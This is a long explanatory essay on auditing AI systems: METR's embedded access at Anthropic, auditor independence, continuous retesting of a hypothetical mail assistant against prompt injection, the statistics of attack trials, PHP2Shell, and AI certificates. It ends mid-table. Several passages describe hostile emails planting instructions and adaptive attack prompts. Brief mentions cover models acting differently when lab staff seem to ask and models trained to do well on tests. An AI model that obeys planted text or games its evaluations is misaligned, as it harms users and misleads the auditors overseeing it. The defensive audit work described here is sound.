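On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier AI company host a team of outside evaluators. The essay calls for AI companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities, and the evaluators would check that the companies keep their promises. The evaluators would have continuing access like that of employees, report incidents, and examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares this to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*).

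Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and in October it began giving a METR team such access. Akinai (2026), in a Japanese news report on the announcement, says that the team has six people and that Anthropic gave them computers and workspace. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Outsiders who know nearly as much as the company can examine that material and publish their conclusions.

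Apollo Research (2026) argues that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon find it hard to verify claims about loss of control. Apollo tests models for deception and would itself benefit from such access. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people.

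Chiodo nevertheless thinks Amodei's plan is naive, because evaluators who work in the same office as the staff and join them for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law who runs a consulting firm, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both do paid work in or near this field, so they may have an interest in how companies arrange audits, but the problem they describe is well known in other professions.

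METR discloses, in a passage that Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few staff for the job, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

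That last objection is the most serious, because it would apply even if none of the evaluators knew the staff. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisors over an unfavourable report, but Anthropic can end METR's access. Doing so after such a report would look very bad, which gives METR some protection, but much less than a legal right to remain would.

OpenAI's arrangement after the Hugging Face breach was much narrower, with fixed questions and a short, supervised visit. The investigators had less time to grow close to the staff, but they were also less likely to discover something they hadn't thought to ask about.

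Evaluators inside a company may also affect the model behavior they are trying to measure. Krywko reports on a study by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, that gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. When the person asking appeared to work at an AI lab, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator who tests a model through a company account should still repeat some tests from an ordinary customer's account.

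Deep access also makes an evaluator worth attacking. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its infrastructure. METR believes the attackers in both cases obtained no sensitive information. A developer has good reason to ask how outside evaluators will protect its secrets, though a company reluctant to share anything could use the same question as an excuse to refuse access.

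### What redaction conceals

Amodei's proposal lets Anthropic redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial rather than technical.

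The first major test came on 5 November, and the result partly supports both sides. METR had examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its main conclusion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), was that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. This was awkward for the company because its chief executive was calling for a slowdown.

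A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. If Anthropic had wanted to use its redaction rights to hide unwelcome conclusions, the finding about the threshold would have been an obvious one to remove.

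However, readers can't check how METR reached its main findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other AI developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might well have reached a different view.

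The agreement did allow METR to disclose that material had been redacted and to say whether its findings depended on that material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than omitting evidence without disclosing it, because readers can at least see where they have to take METR's word.

Even full publication wouldn't fix weaknesses in the tests themselves. Cotra (2026), one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face breach, argued in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science doesn't yet support talk of "auditing" and "verifying". She notes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, and that training may have taught models to do well on the existing tests. If evaluators also keep their evidence secret, other researchers can't use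 it to develop better standards.

A security auditor has an easier task in this respect. Two competent auditors can test the claim "The assistant never sends mail without confirmation" in the same way and should get the same answer. Judging whether "the risk from misalignment is low" depends much more on judgement, so it matters more who makes it and what other experts can check.

### Payment and scope

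An auditor who depends on a client for future work has a reason to be lenient, and can help that client without lying by agreeing to examine only the strongest part of a product. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited assessments of AI systems. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) describes an evaluator who accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. She also warns about firms that assess controls they helped to design.

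Desai objects that the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September, calls for independent assessments without defining independence or who is qualified to carry them out. She proposes remedies that include minimum qualifications and accreditation, which would favour firms like hers. Her objection is still sound, because two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

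A scope can be too narrow even when nobody intends to mislead. METR's October review, by Jurkovic and colleagues, covered the misalignment section of Anthropic's report. The Next Web considers another section more serious, in which Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons had not run on 133 million chats with contractors. The gap lasted about 11 months, until April 2026. Anthropic revealed this itself, but someone who read only METR's review would have judged the company's safety without knowing about it.

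Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR relies on donations, which helps it stay financially independent. Operational independence is harder to judge when evaluators work on the company's computers and in its offices. OpenAI gave METR free use of its models for the Hugging Face investigation. Such access is also a benefit to the evaluator, even if the work can't be done without it.

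Brundage and colleagues propose several ways to protect auditors from this pressure:

- Auditors disclose their financial relationships with the companies they examine.
- Standard contract terms stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.
- People wait for a set period before moving between an AI company and its auditor, in either direction.
- Someone other than the audited company pays, where a workable arrangement exists.
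- A non-profit body with government backing sets standards for auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

The last proposal is modelled on the board that oversees auditors of American public companies. It would address the weakness that Gyges identifies, since an auditor could appeal to someone other than the client, but it would not solve the shortage of expertise. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, and very few organisations could assemble such a team. Strict rules about past employment would worsen the shortage, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that develop them.

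A small company like the mail company can make its audit more independent without waiting for a national board. It can let the auditor propose the scope, pay the fee whatever the result, and agree beforehand that customers may see the full list of findings. A customer can ask who chose what to exclude from the audit and whether the auditor also sold the company any of the controls being examined.

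### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

An independent finding has little value to users if the company ignores it. In November 2026, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* from Harvard University's Belfer Center examined how companies had responded to outsiders' work. The lead author, Stephen Casper, had also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*. He and three colleagues collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

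The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. Of these, 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a real safety hazard under the developers' own safety policies. Of those, 179 also met the researchers' stricter criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

A company's action counted as a response only if the company described a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and publicly connected it to the finding. Only 25 of the significant findings received such a response. Governments did not do much better. The researchers found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had influenced policy in some documented way, and only one case involved binding action.

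Companies may have left fewer than 86% of the problems unrepaired. A developer may fix a weakness quietly, or release a better model without crediting the people who found the fault in the old one. Some findings also describe general tendencies, which a company can't remove with a single change. But outsiders can't tell whether a company fixed a problem quietly or didn't fix it at all, and the company has no obligation to disclose this.

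Fix reviews partly solve this problem for security audits, and they let readers of the WhatsApp reports see which problems remained. Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and call for similar formal steps, from the company's response to verification and follow-up. The mail company could promise in its contract to answer every finding in writing within 30 days and to pay in advance for the auditor's return visit, so that a disappointing first report doesn't lead it to cancel the visit.

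## What makes an audit continuous?

A return visit can confirm that a repair works that day. The following week, the mail company may release new code, or the developer of its rented model may replace it with a newer version under the same name. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion that was accurate at first can become misleading within days or weeks. In continuous auditing, an outsider re-examines the system repeatedly or after particular events, and updates or withdraws earlier conclusions.

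### What can change after the report

Each kind of change undermines only some conclusions, so an auditor who records what each conclusion depends on doesn't have to start again after every change.

| What changes | Example | Conclusions that no longer hold | Conclusions that usually survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer replaces the rented model | How often the assistant obeys planted text or writes a false summary | Access checks and confirmation steps in ordinary code |
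| System prompt | The company adds instructions about attachments | The same rates, and the finding that the prompt contains no secrets | Limits in the code that runs the tools |
| Tools and permissions | The assistant gains access to the calendar | What an attacker could do with a fooled model | Separation between customers' mailboxes |
| Data | The company starts indexing attachments | Who can plant text, and who can retrieve which passages | Limits on sending and fetching |
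| Dependencies and hosting | A package update changes how the server fetches pages | Component checks and network isolation | Attack success rates, if the model's input stays the same |
| Known attacks | Researchers publish a new technique | Rates measured with older attacks, and "difficult to exploit" ratings | Tests that assumed the attack would succeed |

In the mail assistant's test plan, the forged send request remains valid when the model changes because the auditor writes it by hand, but the hostile email test does not. A newer model isn't always more resistant, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4.8.

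Severity ratings can also become outdated. In the WhatsApp audit, Bakos Lang and colleagues saw little danger in a misleading summary, partly because the model had no access to sensitive functions. If Meta gave the model access to one, that reason would no longer hold, even if the model itself had not changed.

### Monitoring, retesting and the right to return

Vendors use "continuous" for three different activities. One is the operator's own monitoring. The mail company can watch its live product for signs of attack, such as a sudden rise in mail to unfamiliar addresses. Monitoring can reveal attacks that no tester thought of, but not flaws that nobody has used yet. The company also decides how to respond to an alert and whether to disclose it.

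In automated retesting, software repeats a set of tests on a schedule or before each release. This can show within minutes that a change has broken the confirmation screen, but not that the tests have become irrelevant because the assistant now reads calendars and nobody has written a test for attacks through calendar entries.

In the third activity, an outside auditor has a standing right to re-examine the system and change the published conclusion without the vendor's consent. Only this is continuous auditing in the sense used here, although the auditor can use evidence from the other two activities. A buyer can recognize it by asking who can withdraw the report and how customers would find out, because a vendor that controls the status page is reporting on itself.

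### Conclusions with conditions

Brundage and colleagues propose that every certification list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the product. It should also define which changes are large enough to require a new examination. When one of those changes occurs, the certification automatically loses its full status, before anyone knows whether there is a problem. The auditor then restores, revises or withdraws it.

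An audit of the mail assistant might conclude that the assistant sends no message without the customer's confirmation. This would hold as long as all outgoing mail passes through the code the auditor read and no other tool can send data out. The audit might also conclude that eight of 770 hostile emails made the model attempt a forbidden action. This would hold only for a named model version, system prompt and set of filters, and for the attacks known on the test date. A new model would suspend the second conclusion but not the first.

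Other industries already work in a similar way. Organisations with an information security certificate must maintain their controls between inspections. An aviation company must apply to amend its approval if it makes changes that mean it no longer meets the requirements. AI products are harder to handle because companies update them much more often and their behaviour can shift gradually. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that experts have not agreed how large a change should trigger a new review.

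They also advise auditors not to overreact, since customers would soon ignore the warnings if every edit to the system prompt suspended the whole report. But small edits can matter. One attack on the Comet browser worked only with three spelling mistakes in it. A reasonable compromise is to run the automated tests after any edit and to call in a person when the product gains a new ability.

### A schedule for the mail assistant

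Brundage and colleagues match how often something is checked to how fast it changes. Auditors examine areas that change slowly, such as governance and incident response, once or twice a year. Releases and incidents trigger their own reviews, and software monitors the parts that change fastest. The mail assistant could be audited on the following schedule. The intervals are illustrative, and a company with riskier customers might shorten them.

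| When | What happens | Effect on the report |
|---|---|---|
| Every code or settings change | Software repeats the tests that don't need the model, such as the forged send request and the attempt to read another customer's mail | A failure blocks the release and alerts the auditor |
| Every day | Software compares the live model version, system prompt, permissions and components with those in the report, and checks for newly published flaws | A mismatch puts the affected conclusions under review |
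| Every week | Software sends 50 hostile emails to a test mailbox | Any theft of data suspends the relevant conclusion |
| New model, system prompt or filter | The auditor's software runs a large comparison between the old and new versions, with some new attacks | The auditor publishes new rates |
| New tool, data source or permission | The auditor revises the threat model and tests the new feature by hand | Conclusions about possible damage stay suspended until the auditor finishes |
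| Incident, new type of attack or critical component flaw | The auditor receives the logs and decides within two working days which conclusions still hold | The auditor confirms, revises or withdraws them |
| Every six months | The auditor checks staff access, runs an incident drill and tests whether customers read the confirmation screen | The auditor renews these conclusions or lets them expire |
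| Every year | The auditor repeats the full audit, partly with new people | All remaining conclusions expire unless renewed |

With only scheduled retests, a tool added the day after a test could go unexamined for three months, even at the quarterly pace that the certification scheme AIUC-1 requires. An auditor can also miss retests that a change should trigger, because the company may forget to report the change or prefer not to. The auditor's software should therefore read the versions and settings from the live system. Where the model developer offers dated versions, the company can also stay on one, so that the model changes only when the company decides.

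### How many trials a retest needs

If each of *n* independent trials succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of no successes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to e^(−*np*), and e^(−3) is about 5%, so the bound is about 3/*n*. To conclude that the success rate is below 1%, an auditor needs about 300 trials without a success, and about 3,000 to conclude that it is below 0.1%.

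The mail company can add up 60 weekly tests of 50 emails to reach 3,000 only if the model, prompt and filters stay the same for all 60 weeks. The count restarts with each new model version.

More trials are necessary to find out whether a new version is worse than the old one. If *p*₁ is the old success rate and *p*₂ the new one, the approximate number of trials for each version is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

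The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false positive in 5% of comparisons between equally resistant versions. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. For a rise from 1% to 3%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.039 / 0.0004, or about 765. A slightly more exact version gives 768, so the auditor should plan for roughly 770 trials per version.

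| Rise in attack success rate | Trials per version |
|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 100 |
| 1% to 5% | 280 |
| 1% to 3% | 770 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% to 0.3% | 7,800 |

The weekly test of 50 emails can therefore reliably catch only a large failure. If the success rate jumped to 10%, at least one email would almost certainly succeed. If it rose from 1% to 3%, there would be a 22% chance that none would succeed. A threefold rise matters to customers because an attacker can try many times.

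These numbers assume independent trials. An auditor might instead write 77 emails and send each one ten times. If the correlation between runs of the same email were 0.5, the 770 runs would provide only about as much information as 140 independent ones. Adding more varied attacks is usually more informative than repeating the same ones.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A company that compared results every week at the 5% significance level could expect two or three false signals a year, about half of them apparent rises. The sensible response to a small rise is to run a second test with new trials. A confirmed theft of data doesn't need that second test, because one success proves that the weakness exists.

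### When software judges the results

Reading 1,540 transcripts after every update is tedious, so testers often have a second model, called a judge, decide whether each attack succeeded. The judge makes mistakes, and when successful attacks are rare, even a few mistakes can badly distort the measured success rate.

Let *s* be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is then:

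*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

If a judge correctly labels 95% of successes and mislabels 2% of failures as successes, a true success rate of 1% appears as 2.9%, and a true rate of 3% appears as 4.8%. The threefold rise then appears as an increase of less than two-thirds, and the auditor needs about 1,700 trials per version, instead of 770, to detect it. At the lower rate, only about a third of the successes the judge reports are real.

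Missed successes cause the opposite problem. If a judge recognises only 80% of successes and records none in 300 trials, the upper bound on the success rate is 1.25% rather than 1%.

An auditor who knows *s* and *f* can calculate the true rate by subtracting *f* from the measured rate and dividing the result by *s* − *f*. But *s* and *f* can change when the product changes. A new model might quote a hostile email while refusing to obey it, and the judge might mistake the quotation for obedience. The measured rate would then rise even if the new model were more resistant. The auditor should recheck the judge against human readers after each change of model, and keep the judge's version fixed during a comparison.

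*AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (Jannawar, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Washington, compared a judge with two cybersecurity professionals on 91 records. They agreed on 94.5%, and none of the disagreements turned a success into a failure or the reverse. This is encouraging, but finding no such errors in 91 records is compatible with a true error rate of about 3%, which is enough to hide the difference between a 1% and a 3% attack success rate.

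The mail company can avoid the problem for its most important tests by using software, rather than a model, to check whether a test document arrived at the attacker's address. A judge is more useful for deciding whether a summary is misleading. Even then, a person can read every case the judge flags (about 23 out of 770 in the first example above) and a random sample of the rest.

### What automated testing finds and misses

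Jannawar also tested how well a fixed list of 279 attack prompts reveals weaknesses. The prompts came from hacking competitions, an industry red-teaming contest and published research. The targets were a basic LLM application, a hardened one and one with document retrieval. A second program then scored its own prompts and adapted them from round to round. Within three to five rounds, the new prompts succeeded against targets that had resisted the whole list.

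Jannawar built the targets, so the speed may not carry over to commercial products. The scoring formula also gives 30% of its weight to avoiding a refusal and 25% to leaking information, so a prompt could score fairly well without obtaining anything valuable. Still, the result agrees with what Nasr and colleagues found about adaptive attacks.

AI systems can search ordinary code for flaws as well as write hostile prompts. The best-known example involves PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. *MAD Bugs*, by the security firm Calif, describes giving Claude about 20 past reports on one PHP function that had caused trouble for two decades. The resulting audit found a 21-year-old flaw.

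Later in 2026, Calif found much more serious flaws in PHP, although others had already searched the same code with AI, including the PHP project, which used Claude Mythos. *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* explains that Calif's researchers did not expect to find anything critical. They succeeded within days by asking about a type of memory error that their colleague Stefan Esser had discovered in 2004.

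Both searches started from an expert's knowledge of earlier mistakes. Calif, which sells that expertise, has published its successes without saying how many similar searches found nothing. But the earlier scans show that a clean result from an AI system depends on what the tester asked it to look for. An auditor should record the model and the questions used, and repeat the search when either improves.

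### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. PHP caps the memory each request may use. A request that hit the cap at the wrong moment could leave half-finished data behind, which PHP later treated as valid. With one common server setup, this could happen before any of the website's own code ran, so the site's login checks would not have helped.

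An external audit had come close to the problem in 2024, when Bossuat, Loayza Meneses and colleagues at the security firm Quarkslab examined PHP within a set time and against an attack model that the PHP team had approved. They found 27 issues, 17 of them relevant to security, according to The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). The budget covered only the most critical parts of the code.

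Calif writes that these auditors rediscovered a memory problem that a user had reported in 2020. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) credits the rediscovery to a developer who was fixing one of the auditors' findings. Nobody could show how to exploit the problem. The security team considered several repairs, each with drawbacks, and could not agree on one. The foundation calls the delay a "structural failure".

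AI-assisted research then removed the reason for waiting. Calif began its audit on 30 July 2026 as part of an OpenAI programme and reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and the security firm Wiz reported further attacks on 24 August. Nobody had publicly demonstrated an attack in the previous six years, but three groups had now reported on the problem within two weeks. A criminal with similar tools might also have found a working attack.

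The PHP team released the fixes on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report. Four days earlier, Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (2026) suggests that the attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. The identifiers of the two flaws leaked on 20 October. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the first suspicious request reached the firm's decoy servers that evening, about 16 hours before the fixes.

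The attacks did much less damage than many people had feared. Whittaker saw no initial wave of mass break-ins, and thinks giving large hosting companies the fix in advance helped. In the second week, Sanabria, a security practitioner, knew of no breaches and found that the public attack programs didn't seem to work. The flaws were hard to exploit, so PHP's users may have been lucky.

Defenders had less time in another case that summer. Searchlight Cyber, whose researcher found a flaw called wp2shell, reports that demonstration attacks circulated within hours of the July patch and that real attacks followed in less than two days. Once a patch is public, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, and AI systems will probably speed this up.

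An annual audit is too slow for this. If the mail company ran its website on PHP, an auditor could have accurately written in September that none of its components had a known critical flaw. That statement would have become false in October even if the company changed nothing. InfoQ reports that operators spent the day of the release working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the new version and how to confirm that it was running. With an up-to-date list of components, they could have answered the first question in seconds.

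Installing the October update didn't fully fix the problem either. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP fixed seven more critical flaws on 19 November, one of which was an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell. Four days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw that reopened the same route. An audit report that marked the problem as resolved in October would have been wrong within a month.

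"No known way to exploit this" should therefore count as a validity condition. The WhatsApp auditors gave some flaws a low rating because the flaws were hard to exploit, which was a judgment about what attackers could do in 2025. Auditors should review such ratings when a much stronger model becomes available, starting with the flaws the company chose not to fix.

### Objections

Continuous auditing costs more than a single visit. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit of a leading AI developer would cost about $300,000 to $600,000 at their lowest assurance level. An audit at the two highest levels, which require continuous access, could cost several million dollars a year. Automation may reduce these costs, although auditors may spend the savings on more computing power.

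A small company needs far less. Trail of Bits spent 12 engineer-weeks on its main WhatsApp audit but only five engineer-days checking the repairs. Reviewing one new feature of the mail assistant should likewise cost much less than a full audit. If that is still too expensive, the company can remove the assistant's riskiest permissions, which also leaves fewer conclusions to keep current.

Developers can also tune the product to pass a fixed set of tests. They might do this without meaning to cheat, by fixing each failure as it appears. The filter learns to block 50 particular emails, and the weekly results improve while customers are no safer. Brundage and colleagues recommend test environments in which the company cannot observe the auditor's tests.

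The auditor still needs some fixed tests, since rates from different attacks aren't comparable. One solution is to use two sets of tests. The first stays the same, to show whether an update has made things worse. The second contains new attacks that the company hasn't seen, and the auditor replaces each one after disclosing it. If results improve on the first set but not on the second, the company has probably tuned its product to the test.

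Automated tools can also overwhelm a company with minor findings. Daubois (2026) reports in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that from 1 July to mid-October 2026, the team published 15 confirmed vulnerabilities and closed 106 reports as invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. Daubois notes that ruling out a false report takes as long as confirming a real one. AI tools now help the team group reports with the same cause, but a person makes every decision.

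The mail company could require each automated finding to include a working demonstration and an explanation of what an attacker would gain. It should be careful about discarding the rest, because a strict filter would have removed the 2020 report about PHP's memory, which looked harmless. The PHP Foundation took on a developer to work through reports that don't qualify as vulnerabilities but could still make the software sturdier (Barron, 2026, *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*). A smaller company could keep such findings in a list and have the auditor review it every six months.

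The last objection is that an auditor that never leaves may become part of the company's operations. Suppose the auditor's software detects attacks on the mail assistant, and the company stops maintaining its own alerts because the auditor's are better. At the next review, the auditor would have to judge a defence it runs itself. Brundage and colleagues call for strict boundaries between auditing and other services. An auditor on a continuous contract also has more future work to lose if it reports something unfavourable.

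The mail company should therefore run its own monitoring and make its own repairs, while the auditor tests whether they work. The contract could let the auditor publish a withdrawal without permission, and require the company to tell customers if it ends the audits early. The auditor would still depend on the company to some extent as long as the company pays it. Having a different firm do the full audit every few years would at least offer a chance to notice what the regular auditor has stopped questioning.

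## What do certificates, laws and agreements require?

A business that wants to buy the mail assistant will probably ask the mail company for a standard report or certificate rather than commission its own audit. The mail company can pay for the report or certificate once and show it to every customer. The usual ones are SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1. Only AIUC-1 requires anyone to test how the assistant behaves under attack.

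Laws and political agreements about outside checks mostly apply to the developers of the largest models, so the mail company could hold all four documents without any AI law requiring any of them.

### SOC 2 reports

SOC 2 reports cover a service provider's controls, the measures it uses to protect its service, such as approving new code before release. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, sets the criteria. Licensed independent accountants use them to assess controls over an organisation's information systems (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Every report covers security, and the provider can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

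A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Suppose the mail company states that a manager approves every change to its live code. For a Type 2 report, the accountant might pick 25 changes from the past year and ask to see the approvals. If two are missing, the report lists them as exceptions, but the accountant's overall opinion may still be favourable. A buyer should therefore read the detailed test results as well as the opinion.

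The company writes the description of its own system and chooses the controls it uses to meet the criteria. If the company doesn't list the confirmation screen as a control, the accountant may never test it. The criteria mention penetration testing as one way to check controls but don't require it.

The accountant's testing can also leave out suppliers. Under the "carve-out" method, the report names the model developer and the controls the mail company expects the developer to have, but the accountant doesn't test those controls. A buyer who wants to know what happens to customers' mail on the developer's servers needs the developer's own report.

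The AICPA is revising SOC 2 and is taking comments on new criteria until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). In November it also published a draft on how a report should describe the system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). The second draft could matter just as much to buyers of AI products, because they rely on the description to learn which model, tools and suppliers the report covers. Both are still drafts, so a report issued in December 2026 uses the existing criteria.

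### The two ISO standards

ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security, requires an organisation to identify its security risks, decide how to treat them, assign responsibility and check that its measures work. An accredited certification body audits the organisation and issues a certificate, which usually lasts three years, with yearly visits in between.

An annex to the standard lists 93 controls, and the organisation records which ones it uses and why it leaves out the others. Two companies with the same certificate can therefore have quite different protections. The certificate also has a scope, which might be "development and operation of the email assistant" or only the company's head office. A buyer can ask for the scope and the organisation's record of controls.

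ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to managing AI. The organisation needs an AI policy, clear responsibilities, and procedures for assessing how its systems affect people and for managing data and suppliers. An auditor might ask how the mail company decided to switch to a new model and who approved the change. The standard sets no maximum attack success rate, so the company could follow its procedure fully and still choose a model that often carries out instructions in hostile emails.

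### How AIUC-1 works

AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-funded start-up, launched it in 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that helped develop it, argues that older AI governance frameworks were written before companies widely used agents, whose mistakes can spread through connected systems.

Zeltser, a security executive who has written about compliance certificates for years, describes AIUC-1 in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. AIUC matched the controls to known threats, including those on OWASP's list for agents.

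Once a year, an auditor accredited by AIUC collects evidence about the company's controls and writes a report. AIUC runs the technical tests itself, repeats them every quarter and issues the certificate. It also revises the standard quarterly, so certificates from different years may reflect different requirements.

The tests use thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026), an announcement by a certified company. That is far more than the 50 hostile emails in the mail assistant's test plan, but the scenarios have to cover many kinds of harm. A buyer of the mail assistant should ask how many scenarios involved text planted in emails, and how many of those attacks succeeded.

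Zeltser identifies several limits on what the certificate shows. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product, tools and data to submit. The mail company could certify a version that only summarises mail, then sell one that also sends it. Documents alone can satisfy some controls in the safety and society areas. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to also ask for the latest quarterly results.

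### The conflict of interest at AIUC

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for agents that pass. It describes its business as "certification, auditing, and insurance for AI agents" in a notice carried by Schellman, the first accredited auditor. Zeltser relays an argument by Zack Korman that this combination creates a conflict of interest at every step. For example, if AIUC fails an agent, it may lose a customer for both certification and insurance. An auditor that is stricter than AIUC would like still depends on AIUC for accreditation.

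SOC 2 and ISO 42001 divide these roles differently. The AICPA governs SOC 2, and outside bodies accredit the firms that certify companies against ISO 42001. Neither arrangement removes the pressure on auditors, because the company chooses and pays its auditor under SOC 2, ISO 42001 and AIUC-1. Zeltser compares AIUC's position to that of the credit rating agencies, whose fees came from the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

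AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict. If a certified agent causes a loss, AIUC may have to pay for it. This reply is somewhat persuasive, because rating agencies had no such stake in the bonds they rated. It is weaker if few certified companies buy the insurance, if the policy excludes the harm, or if AIUC passes most of the risk to other insurers.

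Having money at stake also doesn't guarantee good judgement. Ambac insured mortgage bonds before the 2008 crisis, lost heavily on them, and filed for bankruptcy in 2010. Many of those bonds failed together because they depended on the same housing market. Certified agents could fail together too, because many rely on the same few models, and an attack that works on one may work on others.

AIUC could answer much of the objection by letting another organisation accredit its auditors and publishing its pass rates. Competition among auditors may help less. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced in November that it had become fully accredited, so vendors have a choice of auditor. But Zeltser warns that auditors compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already damaged trust in SOC reports.

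### Combining SOC 2 and AIUC-1

On 19 October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). Desai, whose firm, Schellman, sells both kinds of work, considers this a promising step but adds that better methods don't guarantee credible results.

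Combining an AIUC certificate with a SOC 2 report makes sense because the accountant checks the company's controls while AIUC tests the agent by attacking it. However, AIUC still has the same several roles under this arrangement.

The table applies each document to the mail assistant. A careful auditor might find some of the problems in the last column, but a buyer shouldn't assume the auditor will.

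| Document | Problem it would probably reveal | Problem it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, Type 2 | Former employees kept their access for months | A hostile email makes the assistant send out tax documents |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | The company has no procedure for assessing its suppliers' security | A customer can open another's mail by changing an identifier |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Nobody assessed the effects of switching models | The new model obeys planted text more often than the old one |
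| AIUC-1 | The assistant often obeys planted text in the scenarios tested | The company added a calendar tool after the last test, and attackers can exploit it |

A company can hold several of these at once. Fieldguide already had ISO 42001 certification and a SOC 2 Type 2 report when it gained AIUC-1. Sensiba, which sells assessments of this kind, notes that some controls overlap, especially in governance and data security, so a company with one certificate has less work for the next. The overlap also means that three certificates are not three independent checks of everything they cover.

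A buyer can look up some certificates. The Cloud Security Alliance has added AIUC-1 to its public registry of security certifications. An entry can show that a vendor holds a certificate, but the buyer still needs the report to find out whether the certificate covers the model version and tools on sale.

### What the rules ask for

The table compares the main rules and agreements that governments had adopted by December 2026. None of them requires an outside security audit of an ordinary LLM application such as the mail assistant.

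| Rule or agreement | Who must act | Evaluation or audit? | Who may do the work | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
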